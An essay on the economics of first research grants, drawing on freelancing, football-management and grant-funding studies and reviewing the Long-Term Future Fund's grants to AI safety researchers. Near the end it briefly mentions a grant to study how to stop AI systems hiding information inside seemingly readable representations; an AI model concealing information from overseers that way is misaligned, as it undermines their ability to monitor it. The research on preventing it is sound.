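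Even newcomers who do bid low may not bid low enough. Cui (2025), in *Bidding for Reputation*, analysed nearly three million bids for programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where new workers started with low bids and raised them after good reviews. In Cui's model of the market, this behaviour increases the number of workers with reviews by 52%. But for one representative worker, 35% of the value of a first review goes to the worker and 65% goes to future employers, so the worker has no reason to bid lower for the sake of the employers' share. Cui estimates that the best subsidy for hiring workers without reviews would raise the total gains of everyone on the site by 22%. However, about half of what employers will pay for a worker's good record reflects skills learned on the job, so the subsidy would pay for training as well as information.

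A newcomer to research can also offer to work for less, by doing an unpaid project or living on a small stipend. A 20% discount on a short data-entry job costs the worker little, but only someone with savings or a family that can help can work for six months without pay. A first grant gives people without that support the same chance to show their ability.

### Hiring 952 people at random

Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested whether a first job helps people because it shows employers what they can do. In 2010 she used oDesk, a freelancing website, to advertise ten-hour jobs copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and used the rest as a comparison group.

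People who did the work received a public rating from one to five, based on measures such as speed and accuracy. Half of those hired could receive only a bland comment with the rating. The other half, if they scored at least four, received a detailed comment on their speed and accuracy relative to others and whether they had met the deadline.

Over the next two months, people who had never worked on the site before earned an average of $10 in the comparison group, $27 in the group with bland comments and $30 in the group with detailed ones. The share who found any work rose from 12% to 30%. People who had already worked on the site gained nothing measurable from another job with a bland comment, as one would expect if employers already had some idea of their ability. But experienced workers who got detailed comments earned $187, compared with $101 for those who got bland ones.

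Pallais gives several reasons to think that information, rather than training, caused these gains. People worked for only 7.6 hours on average, without guidance. Both groups did the same task, so training cannot explain why the detailed comments made a difference. Among people with high ratings, a comment that revealed a missed deadline reduced later earnings by about $35, which training would not do. But few people with high ratings missed the deadline, and the estimate becomes very imprecise when Pallais adjusts for other differences between workers.

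Pallais also used timing to check whether other employers were impressed by the hiring itself. They could see the new job as soon as it began, but could not see the rating until nine to eleven days later. The workers she hired won no more outside jobs than the comparison group while they were working for her, but significantly more in the week after the ratings appeared.

The evidence is less clear for newcomers than for experienced workers, because the detailed comments made no significant difference to newcomers. Being hired may also have encouraged people to apply for more jobs. Over the next two months, the people Pallais hired sent about 24 more applications than the comparison group, which averaged 26. After she adjusted for the types of jobs and workers, their success rate per application was only slightly higher, at about 4.4% compared with 4.0%. She points out that people with better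 prospects have good reason to apply more often, so the extra applications are consistent with her explanation.

### The gain to the whole market

To test whether the people she hired had taken later jobs from others, Pallais compared the site's 74 job categories by how strongly her hiring had affected them. Employment rose and pay fell in the more affected categories relative to the others. She estimated that her hiring led people on the site to work 950 more hours a week in total. This is close to the 1,010 additional hours worked by those she had hired, which suggests that they displaced few others.

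Over six months, the additional work was worth about $52,000 to workers and $2,800 to employers. Pallais subtracted the value of everyone's time from this total, including the hours spent on the jobs she hired for, whose output was useless. Her middle estimate of the net gain is $20,675, with a range from $2,747 to $37,655 under her other assumptions about the value of time. This calculation does not rest on random assignment, and her estimate of the additional hours is too imprecise to rule out no increase. The benefit to the market is therefore much less certain than the benefit to the people she hired.

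Pallais spent an average of $16.64 on each person she hired. These workers earned about $20 more within two months and $66 more within six, but none of that money went to her. An ordinary employer would have had no reason to hire them for useless work, even if the benefit to everyone else exceeded the cost.

### Mediocre football managers

Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2017), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, looked among English football managers for the mediocre workers that Terviö's model predicts. Using results from about 75,000 games over 38 seasons, they estimated every manager's ability for each month from the games played so far, adjusting for the club's wage bill and other advantages. They could then compare each experienced manager at the time of hiring with the newcomers of the previous ten years, using only results the club could have known.

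In more than a fifth of 755 such hires, the experienced manager was worse than the average newcomer. In 43%, the manager was below the threshold that would have maximized average ability in the long run. Clubs had little reason to hope that these managers would improve, because 82% were still below it at the end of the job.

Terviö's original model can explain why clubs hire managers who are slightly better than the average newcomer, but not why they hire worse ones. Peeters and colleagues suggest that clubs do so because they fear bankruptcy. In their model, workers stay for at most two periods and can sign binding contracts, so rivals can't hire them away. If talent is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a worker below 0.1 would bankrupt the employer, an employer that discounts the future by 5% per period will keep anyone above 0.32. Without the risk of bankruptcy, it would keep only those above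 0.58. A newcomer would produce more on average than a worker at 0.32, but would have a one in ten chance of bankrupting the employer.

Clubs that spent more of their income on wages were more likely to choose a mediocre experienced manager over a newcomer, although this does not prove that money troubles were the cause. Replacing all the mediocre managers with newcomers would have raised the average ability of working managers by a modest 0.11 standard deviations. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that additional newcomers would have been as good as those the clubs hired, and clubs presumably hired the most promising first.

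### From data entry and football to research

Ability is harder to judge in research than in data entry or football management. A first research project takes months, and experts may disagree about whether it was any good. Employers can judge data entry within days by counting errors. Football managers' teams play about 40 games a season, with an agreed measure of success. Within two months, managers' past results explain more than 80% of the differences in their estimated ability, partly because each new estimate includes the earlier games.

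Terviö's model assumes that one period reveals talent perfectly. If talent instead follows a bell curve, and the only evidence employers ever get is as reliable as a single published paper in theoretical computer science, the loss from trying too few people is about 70% of what it would be with a perfect test. Testing a researcher also costs far more than making one of Pallais's hires. The $20,000 first grant in the worked example would have paid for about 1,200 of those hires.

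Two other differences make newcomers to research more valuable than these studies suggest. One researcher's discovery usually helps others, whereas one football club's win is another's loss, so better managers do not increase the number of wins, as Peeters and colleagues acknowledge. A research field with growing funding can also support newcomers without removing anybody, while football has a fixed number of jobs, so every newcomer replaces someone.

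The effect of visibility on the comparison is less clear. A football result is public at once, but perhaps only a mentor and a grantmaker will read a newcomer's unfinished draft. If only one employer knows that someone is good, it can hire that person before others notice, which gives it more reason to run the trial. But if that employer has no vacancy after the trial, a good researcher may leave the field because nobody else knows they are good.

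### A funder that cares about the whole field

Information about a researcher is a public good in the economist's sense, because one organisation can use it without leaving less for others. But only one organisation can employ the researcher full-time. When more organisations know about a good result, it is more likely that one will hire the researcher and that the job will suit them, but the gain is not multiplied by the number of organisations that know.

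A funder that wants better research in a field benefits no matter who hires the good people it finds. In the worked example, a research group that kept only one in ten of the good people it found would gain 0.085 units from each test's information. That is less than the 0.11 units the test loses as a project, so the group would be right not to run it. A funder that counts good research wherever it happens can count the full 0.85 units. By this standard, a grantee who leaves early for a better job elsewhere, as Bryce Cai did, may be a success.

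The value of the information also depends on whom the organisations that hire the successful newcomers would have hired otherwise. If they could have hired people who produce 4 units per $100,000, twice the funding bar, the information is worth only 0.21 units. It is worth even less if the newcomers would have found those jobs without the test.

A funder that cares about the field can still have the fear that Peeters and colleagues describe. A small fund whose donors might leave after an embarrassing failure is in much the same position as a club facing bankruptcy, and may prefer a dull applicant with a track record to a more promising newcomer. When several funders would benefit equally from a $20,000 test, each would rather another paid for it, so they may all wait. The funder that makes the most follow-on grants has the strongest reason to pay, either by running tests itself or by giving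 money to a smaller fund that does.

### Publishing or withholding the results

Others can use a test result only if they know about it, but publishing a bad result can hurt the researcher who was tested. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would not let Pallais post detailed comments about people with low ratings, because it feared the comments would harm them.

The worked example gives a rough idea of what other funders lose by not knowing about earlier failures. Suppose all 84 people who fail the test apply to a second funder, which tests them again without knowing they failed. It expects to gain 0.74 units per test but loses about 0.12 on average. Knowing about the earlier failures would save it the equivalent of about $6,000 per applicant. A public record of failure could easily cost the researcher more than that in lost pay.

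Sharing the verdict privately with other funders, with the researcher's permission, would save most of the money and do less harm, but it would also give a single reader's mistake more influence. A second test would find two of the three strong people whom the first one missed, and nobody will run it if every funder relies on the first verdict. If the second funder receives the work along with the verdict, it can form its own opinion by reading for a few hours instead of spending another $20,000.

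Publishing only the good results gives the other grantees limited protection. If a funder lists all 100 people who received a first grant and later praises 16 of them, readers can identify the other 84.

Public evaluations also tend to become too generous to be useful, even when funders are willing to publish them. Before Pallais's experiment, 64% of low-paid data-entry workers on oDesk had a rating of exactly five out of five. She matched her own ratings to this pattern, and gave fives to many workers in the slowest or least accurate third. On Freelancer.com, about 80% of the ratings in Cui's data were fives. A grantmaker who expects to work with a researcher again has at least as much reason to be generous as these employers do.

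A single public score is least useful when funders want different things. In an online experiment, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (*Beyond the Stars*, 2025) found that ratings helped consumers when they all agreed on which product was better, but not when their tastes differed. If one funder values careful experiments and another wants new theory, a description of what the researcher did would help both more than a score would.

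Private feedback to the researcher avoids most of these problems. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, such feedback changed how the better workers behaved, although no employer saw it. Researchers who learn that their project was strong can apply for harder jobs and show the evaluation to employers, while those who learn that it was weak can choose another career without a public record of failure.

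### When several funders claim the same career

Several funders often pay for parts of one career, and each can present the whole career as its own success. For example, Emergent Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund both funded Jason Crawford, so a donor who added up their results could count his writing twice.

This can happen even when every funder is honest about what would have happened without its money. Suppose a fellowship programme and a grantmaker each spend $150,000 on a researcher who needs both grants to produce any research, and who produces 5 units with them. Each funder can truthfully say that its $150,000 made the difference between 5 units and none, a return of 3.3 units per $100,000, well above the funding bar of 2. But together they spent $300,000, so the true return is 1.7 units per $100,000. Grants that just met the bar would have produced 6 units for the same money.

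The fellowship programme can avoid this mistake by counting the money its decision will draw from others. If it expects the grantmaker to follow, it should subtract the 3 units that the grantmaker's $150,000 would have produced elsewhere. That leaves 2 units for its own $150,000, or 1.3 per $100,000, so it should not start. But once the fellowship is over, the grantmaker is right to continue, because $150,000 now buys 5 units.

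The opposite error can occur when either funder would have paid for everything alone. Each can then correctly conclude that its own money made no difference, but if both withdraw for that reason, the research never happens.

For reporting to donors, funders could divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each funder's share is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. In both examples, each funder gets credit for 2.5 units, so the shares add up to the actual total of 5. But these shares are a poor guide to decisions. Using them, the grantmaker would see a return of 1.7 units per $100,000 and refuse to continue after the fellowship, losing 5 units to save money worth 3 units.

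Funders can also double count information. If a fellowship has already shown that someone is strong, a small grant the following month reveals little more, and the second funder should not claim to have discovered them. The funders of a field could check their combined record by counting each researcher once and dividing the total output by the funders' total spending, including money for people who left the field.

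## Telling what a grant reveals from what it causes

Counting each researcher once gives a field's funders an accurate total of the people they backed, but it doesn't show why those people did well. Suppose a newcomer receives a $20,000 first grant and five years later runs a respected research group. The funder may have chosen well, the money may have helped, the grant's prestige may have attracted more funding, or someone else might have found this person anyway. All four can be partly true of the same career, and each implies a different value for scouting.

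### Four explanations for one success

If the funder chose well, the researcher already had the ability and would have shown it with another funder's money. The grant worked as scouting only if the funder learned of this ability from the first project rather than from the application.

If the grant made the researcher better, for instance by paying for six months of study, the funder bought training. The funder should offer such grants to the people who would improve most, who may not be the most able.

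The worst case for scouting is a grant that helps its recipient through prestige. Later funders mistake the first grant for evidence of quality and give the researcher money that would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. The researcher gains, but the field learns nothing and gets no more research than before.

If someone else would have found the researcher anyway, the first grant at most led to an earlier discovery. In the worked example, the information from each test was worth 0.85 units. If half of the strong researchers who pass would have received the same follow-on grant from another funder, the value falls to 0.29 units. It drops by two-thirds rather than half because the funder still wastes the same amount on ordinary researchers who pass.

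### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

Simply comparing grantees with rejected applicants doesn't separate these explanations. Howell's study of the energy awards removed one of them, good selection, by comparing only applicants close to the cut-off, who should be much alike. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If applicants just above the cut-off later do much better than those just below it, the grant probably caused the difference.

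Researchers can check the method by testing whether applicants on either side of the funding line had similar records before the decision, and whether a comparable jump appears between neighbours elsewhere in the ranking, where there should be none.

Because the method compares applicants whom the funder rated about equally, just above and below the funding line, it can't measure how well the funder selects. It also can't separate the effect of a grant's practical help from that of its prestige, since people above the line get both. If rejected applicants soon find other money, the two groups will look alike even if funding helps. The result applies only to applicants near the line, who may benefit more or less from a grant than the panel's favourites.

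### Dutch grants for recent PhDs

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the method to a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. Sociologists use "Matthew effect" to mean that early success brings more success. Among narrow winners, 26% later won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of narrow losers. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in grants, excluding the first. Winning also raised the chance of being a full professor 10 to 16 years later from 19% to 28%.

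The grant had no visible effect on research output. Publications, citations and the h-index rose gradually with an applicant's rank, without a jump at the cut-off. This suggests that winners did not get their later funding by doing better research. Bol and colleagues think prestige is a likely reason winners got more funding, but point out that the grant may also have given them time to write a better second proposal.

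Part of the gap arose because fewer of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant. Only 40% of them ever did, compared with 59% of the narrow winners, and the difference was not because losers had left academia or the country. Of those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, at their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. The lower application rate therefore explains a little under a third of the gap, or about half if the extra applicants would have succeeded as often as the winners.

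Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel, in *Up or out?*, used tax and university records to study the same Dutch programme, including its grants for more senior researchers. Six years after applying, winners were 6 percentage points more likely to work in academia, 7 points more likely to be full professors and 5 points more likely to have won a further grant. They earned no more than losers and were 10 points less likely to have a permanent contract, perhaps because losers started looking for secure jobs sooner. Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that departments may keep researchers because they bring in money, which would help their careers without making them better researchers or revealing how good they are.

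A larger study found a much smaller effect. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison for 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early-career winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of rejected applicants. Among applicants near the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and the small remainder could be chance. So these funders were choosing people who were more likely to succeed anyway, although they had far more information about applicants than a funder of newcomers has.

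Prestige did not seem to sway reviewers in these programmes, since earlier winners got no better scores on later applications than similar people who had lost. But winners were more likely to apply again, with an average applicant having a 36% chance of doing so within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. The study followed people only within one funder, so it can't distinguish losers who won a grant elsewhere from those who gave up.

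### Does rejection make people better?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found an apparent benefit of narrowly missing a grant. They compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant, averaging $1.3 million over five years, with 623 who had narrowly missed one. But a near miss also raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records by 12.6 percentage points over the next ten years.

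In the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by near-miss scientists who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The near-miss scientists published about as many papers as the winners, even though they received an average of $270,000 less from the NIH over those years.

Rejection could have taught the near-miss applicants something, or it could have driven out the weaker ones. To test the second possibility, Wang and colleagues removed winners with many papers but few highly cited ones, until the same share of each group remained. This raised the winners' average as much as removing that many people could, but the near-miss group's average was still higher. The researchers concluded that the loss of weaker applicants could explain only part of the difference.

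The test can fail if winners and losers leave for different reasons. Suppose there are 100 people on each side of the line, with ability spread evenly from 0 to 1. Thirty winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, such as family or a job in industry, while the 42 least able losers leave. Removing the 12 least able of the remaining winners brings both groups to 58 people. The remaining losers then have an average ability of 0.71 and the remaining winners 0.59, even though rejection did not improve anyone.

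*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* supports this explanation. It also found that narrow losers were better cited, but only among people who later applied again. Among everyone near the cut-off, narrow winners and losers were cited at about the same rate. One of the study's reviewers noted that the advantage seemed to come from just one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

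A funder should therefore not expect rejection to improve people. But someone who narrowly missed a grant and is still doing research several years later deserves to be considered again, whether the rejection made them better or the weaker applicants who also missed out had already quit.

### When rejected applicants find other money

Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships and standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. Winning either one led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 20% for fellowship winners and 7% for grant winners. One explanation they offer is that rejected applicants find other funding. If so, the small effect means that one funder's refusal changes little, not that research money is useless.

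Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, found something similar at the European Research Council, which runs Europe's largest competitive grant scheme. They followed 6,777 finalists from the 2007 to 2013 competitions for up to nine years. Near the cut-off, winning had no significant effect on publications or citations, except for early-career grants in physics. Winners' papers acknowledged a larger number of European Union funds than losers' papers, but not a larger number of funds in total. The losers may still have had less money, because the study counted funds rather than euros and included funds held by co-authors.

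Grants seem to matter more where there is little other money. Ghirelli and colleagues describe a study of scientists in the former Soviet Union, where a cash grant led to about two extra publications in three years and kept more people in science. In Chile, a grant from what was practically the only national source of research money also added about two publications. These countries differ from the United States in many other ways, but we would expect this pattern if rejected applicants elsewhere find another funder.

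The cut-off results may also miss benefits to stronger applicants. Ghirelli and colleagues compared all winners with the best losers over time and found gains in several fields, including chemistry and medicine. The gains seemed to come from the top-ranked winners. The best people may benefit most from a grant, but a good panel will also pick people whose output would have risen faster than the losers' without one.

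*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that grants to young Russian medical scientists did not increase their output relative to that of rejected applicants. Pooling the Russian data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small positive effect, which the study attributes to the natural growth of scientists who already published a lot rather than to the grants. In Denmark, as in the Netherlands, the effect on careers looks larger than the effect on research. Ghirelli and colleagues cite a study that found no effect of Danish grants on project leaders' publications, although postdoctoral fellows were cited more. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?*, cite another in which Danish grantees were about twice as likely to become full professors.

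Some studies find larger benefits. In *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) paired winners of Swiss project grants with losers who had similar records and review scores. Winners published about one more article a year for three years, and the effect was particularly large for younger researchers. *The impact of individual mentored career development (K) awards* found that NIH awards for supervised research raised the likelihood of winning a first independent NIH grant by 24.1%. Pairing accounts only for recorded differences, so part of the Swiss gain may still be due to good selection.

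The estimated effect of a grant also depends on who counts as a loser. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared winners and losers among 814 applicants for early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council. Winners later raised more research money, but overall they did not publish more or receive more citations. Women who won, however, were cited more than women who lost. The study left out 45 losers, a tenth of all losers, because they had won an early-career award from another funder. It therefore measures the effect of having any early-career award, which is probably larger than the effect of the council's decision, since some applicants the council rejects are funded anyway.

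### When success confirms the funder's choice

Applicants just above and just below the Dutch cut-off were about equally good, but those above it were two and a half times as likely to win a mid-career grant later. A council that looked only at the later grants would conclude that it had picked the right people, even if it had chosen at random.

This is a risk for any funder that makes follow-on grants partly because of earlier ones. It then counts the second grant as proof that the first was a good choice. In a small field, several funders may do this in turn, so that one lucky decision looks like the independent judgement of three or four organisations.

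Better evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Habryka recommended Tegan McCaslin's second grant, he cited her drafts and the people who vouched for her, evidence that could have counted against her if it had been poor. But the first grant had let her spend much of the year on research. Someone the fund turned down in March might have had no drafts to show by November. So although the fund learned a lot about McCaslin, it didn't learn how the people it rejected would have used the money.

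A funder could check its judgement by asking an expert to compare the later work of grantees and rejected applicants, without telling the expert who received a grant. It should not measure success by later grants or job titles, because its own decision may have produced them.

### Strong researchers who disappear

A funder usually notices when it has backed an ordinary researcher, because it reads the disappointing work, but it rarely notices when it has refused a strong one. In the worked example, the funder loses 27 units on the 9 ordinary people who pass the test and misses 48 units of possible gains from the 3 strong people who fail it, but it sees only the smaller loss.

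This can lead a funder to make its test too strict. Suppose it reacts to the 9 disappointing follow-on grants by raising its standard, so that 50% of strong researchers and 5% of ordinary ones now pass. The share of follow-on grants that go to strong researchers rises from 44% to 53%, so the funder's record looks better. But the value of each test's information falls from 0.85 units to 0.67, because the funder now rejects five strong researchers per hundred applicants instead of three.

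A funder can identify some of these people if it keeps a list of the applicants it turned down. Examples are the most cited of the rejected Dutch psychologists whom Bornmann and colleagues followed. But such a list can't show who would have been productive if rejection had not driven them out of research.

Even a small funder can look up its rejected applicants two and five years later and note what they are doing and who else has funded them. This would show how many of them another funder had found anyway. But if an applicant has left the field, the funder can't tell whether they were weak or merely discouraged. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, which costs nothing and might persuade more of them to try again.

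### Lotteries among borderline applicants

A funder has to give money to some of the people it would otherwise refuse to find out how good they are. Doing this for everyone would be expensive. In the worked example, a $200,000 follow-on grant to someone who failed the test loses about 2.3 units on average, and the funder would have to make 28 such grants to find one strong researcher. But when several applicants look equally good and there isn't enough money for all of them, the funder loses almost nothing by choosing among them by lot.

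A funder could support its favourites outright, reject the clearly weak applications and hold a lottery for the rest, then track all the applicants. Comparing lottery winners with losers would estimate the effect of the grant. Comparing favourites with lottery winners, who were also funded, would help show whether the funder can identify stronger researchers in advance.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
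|---|---|
| Favourites and lottery winners | How well the funder chose, since both groups received grants |
| Lottery winners and lottery losers | What the grant caused, through help or prestige |
| Lottery winners with a public award and those with a private one | How much of the effect came from prestige |
| Lottery losers who found other money and those who didn't | How many people someone else would have found anyway |

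Comparing favourites with lottery winners works only if the grant helps both groups about equally. If it helps stronger people more, the funder's choices will look better than they were. A funder that publishes its grants would also find it awkward to keep some awards private, though it could delay announcing a randomly chosen half of them.

None of these comparisons shows whether the results of a person's first project predict the results of their next one. To find out, the funder would also need to award follow-on grants by lottery among people whose first results were middling. An expert could then judge the second projects without seeing the first ones, and the funder could check whether people with better first results also did better the second time.

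Small funders can detect only large effects with a lottery. A lottery needs about 90 winners and 90 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one Bol and colleagues found (10% versus 26%). It needs about 6,000 of each to have the same chance of detecting the difference in the replication (18% versus 20%). Several funders could pool their results if they used the same rules and recorded the same outcomes.

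The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences in the UK, already runs a lottery for small grants. Since 2022, it has chosen at random among the applications that experts judge good enough. The grants are worth up to £10,000, and Swain, a vice-president of the Academy, described them as suited to innovative ideas and pilot studies. This makes them more like first grants than the large awards in most cut-off studies are. The Academy says it uses a lottery because it is simple, fair and less work for assessors. In autumn 2024, it extended the lottery trial to seed funding for early-career researchers.

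The early results mostly concern who applies. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), many more researchers from ethnic minorities applied and won over the first four rounds, and rejected applicants seemed to accept the outcome more readily. SmartyGrants, an Australian company that makes software for grantmakers, reports that applications also came from more institutions. A senior Academy official told the company that the lottery had attracted people who might previously have ruled themselves out. If that is right, the Academy used to miss some strong researchers because they never applied.

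The Academy has promised a full analysis that will cover the effects on grant outcomes. SmartyGrants reports that about 27% of some 900 applications succeed in each round, so four rounds would produce around 970 winners. If a third of the unsuccessful applicants had passed the quality check, there would be nearly as many losers to compare them with, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points in the share who later won a larger grant. But because everyone who passes the check enters the lottery, the trial has no group chosen by experts to compare with the lottery winners. To learn whether its experts could have picked the better researchers, the Academy would need to have them score the applications before the draw and keep the scores sealed until the projects were finished.

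## The record of small grants to individuals in AI safety

The Long-Term Future Fund has the best documented record of small grants to individuals in AI safety. It explained many of its early decisions at length, and an outside researcher later looked up how they turned out. It is still hard to tell how much the fund learned from funding these people.

### From established organisations to individuals

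In the Long-Term Future Fund's first two rounds, its manager, Nick Beckstead, gave mostly to established organisations and published little about his reasons. A new team that included Habryka took over in 2018 and began making more speculative grants, many of them to individuals. In the spring 2019 round, 18 of the 21 grants went to individuals or to small projects that one person had applied for. These 18 grants made up $625,150 of the $875,150 awarded. Some of the round's grants drew scathing public criticism.

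The fund then grew quickly. Asya Bergal became its chair in February 2021 and let people apply at any time instead of in three fixed rounds a year. Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) reports that applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. The table combines her figures for 2020 with those from Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) and the fund's next report.

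| Period | Grants | Total | Average grant | Share of all applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3 million | $38,000 | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 | 19% |

The average grant barely changed, so the fund grew by backing more people. In 2022 and early 2023, it accepted half of the applications it did not immediately reject. A funder that accepts so many has to do much of its selecting later, when grantees ask for a second grant.

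But the funding bar kept changing. It rose at the end of 2022, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field. By the fund's own ratings, the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 the fund was so short of money that it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar. The bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early 2023 level by the following spring. Someone who won a first grant in early 2022 and did well could have found a second one much harder to get, for reasons unrelated to their work. This is the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe, and it makes first grants less valuable as a test.

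For early 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund returned to a fixed round, partly to reset its funding bar again, and still invited people who wanted to change careers. When it announced its closure in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left. Its old managers will oversee the spending of up to three-quarters of that, and the rest will go to the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund will still support individuals but will focus mainly on new organisations. EA Funds argues that the field already has many programmes for finding and developing people but far fewer for helping them start something.

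### Looking up the first grantees

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each person on Google and on two forums where people in the field publish, deliberately spending little time on each, to judge whether the grant had achieved its purpose or something similarly valuable.

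| Sempere's rating | Total funding | Number of grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | $178,500 | 6 | $29,800 |
| In line with expectations | $147,250 | 5 | $29,500 |
| Below hopes | $80,000 | 3 | $26,700 |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 | 3 | $36,700 |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 6 | $48,000 |
| All rated grants | $803,650 | 23 | $34,900 |

The table leaves out five grants worth $195,000, which Sempere did not rate because of possible conflicts of interest.

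Sempere described the outcome as a 30 to 40% success rate and found it intuitively disappointing. The rate is higher by number of grants, since 11 of the 23 (48%), which received 41% of the money, met or beat expectations. This rate depends heavily on six grants with very little information, which received more than a third of the money. If all six went well, the rate is 74%, and if we ignore them it is 65%. Sempere at first took a lack of public results as a sign of failure, but after following up on some grants discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

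A grant could also count as a success yet teach the fund little. Vyacheslav Matyuhin received $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. He told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre running until 2020, when it became financially independent and moved its events online. Sempere rated this "as successful as expected" but added that the case for the centre's impact looked much the same as three years earlier.

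### Why the success rate says little

Sempere thought the success rate might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. One reader thought that a fund with so many good results was being too cautious. The figures can't settle this because they don't show how much any success was worth. Suppose 40% of one fund's grants succeed and each success produces 3 units per $100,000, while 10% of another fund's succeed and each produces 30. If failures produce nothing, the first fund averages 1.2 units per $100,000, which is below the bar of 2 in the worked example, and the second averages 3.

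The rate also has no point of comparison, because nobody rated another funder's grants in the same way, or the later work of people the fund had turned down. Sempere judged each grant against its own purpose, so a modest plan carried out competently could rate higher than an ambitious one that partly succeeded.

The review covers only one retraining grant, presumably the $10,000 that Orpheus Lummis received to study before a PhD. The fund rarely paid people just to learn in 2019, but it often did by 2022. More than 25 of the grants that Bergal and colleagues list mention "upskilling" or something similar, with amounts from $1,000 to $110,000. A success rate for the 2019 grants is therefore a poor guide to retraining grants.

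### Experienced applicants did better

Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the others. Someone who read the unpublished notes on each grant had a similar impression, that people who had previously done useful work, as opposed to prestigious work, went on to do more of it, and that few of the results were surprising.

This is partly encouraging for scouting, because it suggests that quality carries over from one project to the next. But when an applicant has already done similar work, the fund can largely judge their quality by reading it, so the grant mainly buys research.

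The fund may have been right to try inexperienced grantees despite their poor results, just as the test in the worked example is worth running even though most people fail it. To judge these bets, we would need to know how many newcomers did well and whether the fund then gave those people more money. Sempere's published figures don't separate newcomers from the rest.

The fund may also have been testing the wrong people. An applicant with a strong record is already above the bar, while one with no record and a vague plan may be so far below it that one good project would not be enough to reach it. The best people to test are in between, such as someone who has finished one serious piece of unpaid work that experts disagree about.

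The fund's managers generally had 3 to 10 hours a week for it, on top of other work. A former manager, replying to Bergal's reflections, wrote that they relied heavily on personal networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew of were much more likely to get money, and promising people outside those circles were much less likely to be noticed. If that is right, many first grants went to people the managers already knew of, who least needed testing.

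We shouldn't put much weight on the difference Sempere saw, though. It rests on one person's ratings of 23 grants, and experienced people tend to leave more traces online, which would make them look more productive in a review based on web searches. Sempere also saw drawbacks in the obvious lesson, which is to let people prove themselves through unpaid work before funding them.

### From a first grant to later ones

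At least four of the 18 people with individual grants in the spring 2019 round later received more money from the fund, including Tegan McCaslin and Alex Lintz. Lintz got $17,900 for a workshop on careers in AI governance and, in January 2023, $69,940 for six months of his own work in that area.

Alex Turner's record is the longest. The fund gave him $30,000 in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and $31,500 in 2022. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved $220,000 for a further year of research. Habryka had doubted Turner's research direction in 2019, and he wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he still disagreed with the directions Turner chose. But he said Turner had produced more insight from them than he expected, and he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. He also considered it more important to encourage work that shows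 him to be partly wrong about a research direction than work whose effects he can predict.

The fund learned something about Turner and a little about his ideas. In the worked example, a $30,000 test loses 0.17 units as a project. If the people who pass can expect only one more grant of $30,000, the information is worth 0.13 units, which is less than the loss. If they can expect about $427,000, the total of Turner's later grants, it is worth 1.8 units. The 1.8 figure overstates what the first grant alone achieved, since each later decision also drew on newer work. But the example shows that a funder who makes small second grants can still justify the first one if it expects to keep supporting the people who do well.

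A grantee's eventual results can be far from the first proposal, as happened with Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith. Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 to study how to stop AI systems from hiding information inside representations that look readable. Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, and his topics ranged from language-model tools for researchers to the way training shapes an AI system's values. Both ended up working on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Cunningham was first author of the resulting paper, and in October 2023 both received further grants for this work.

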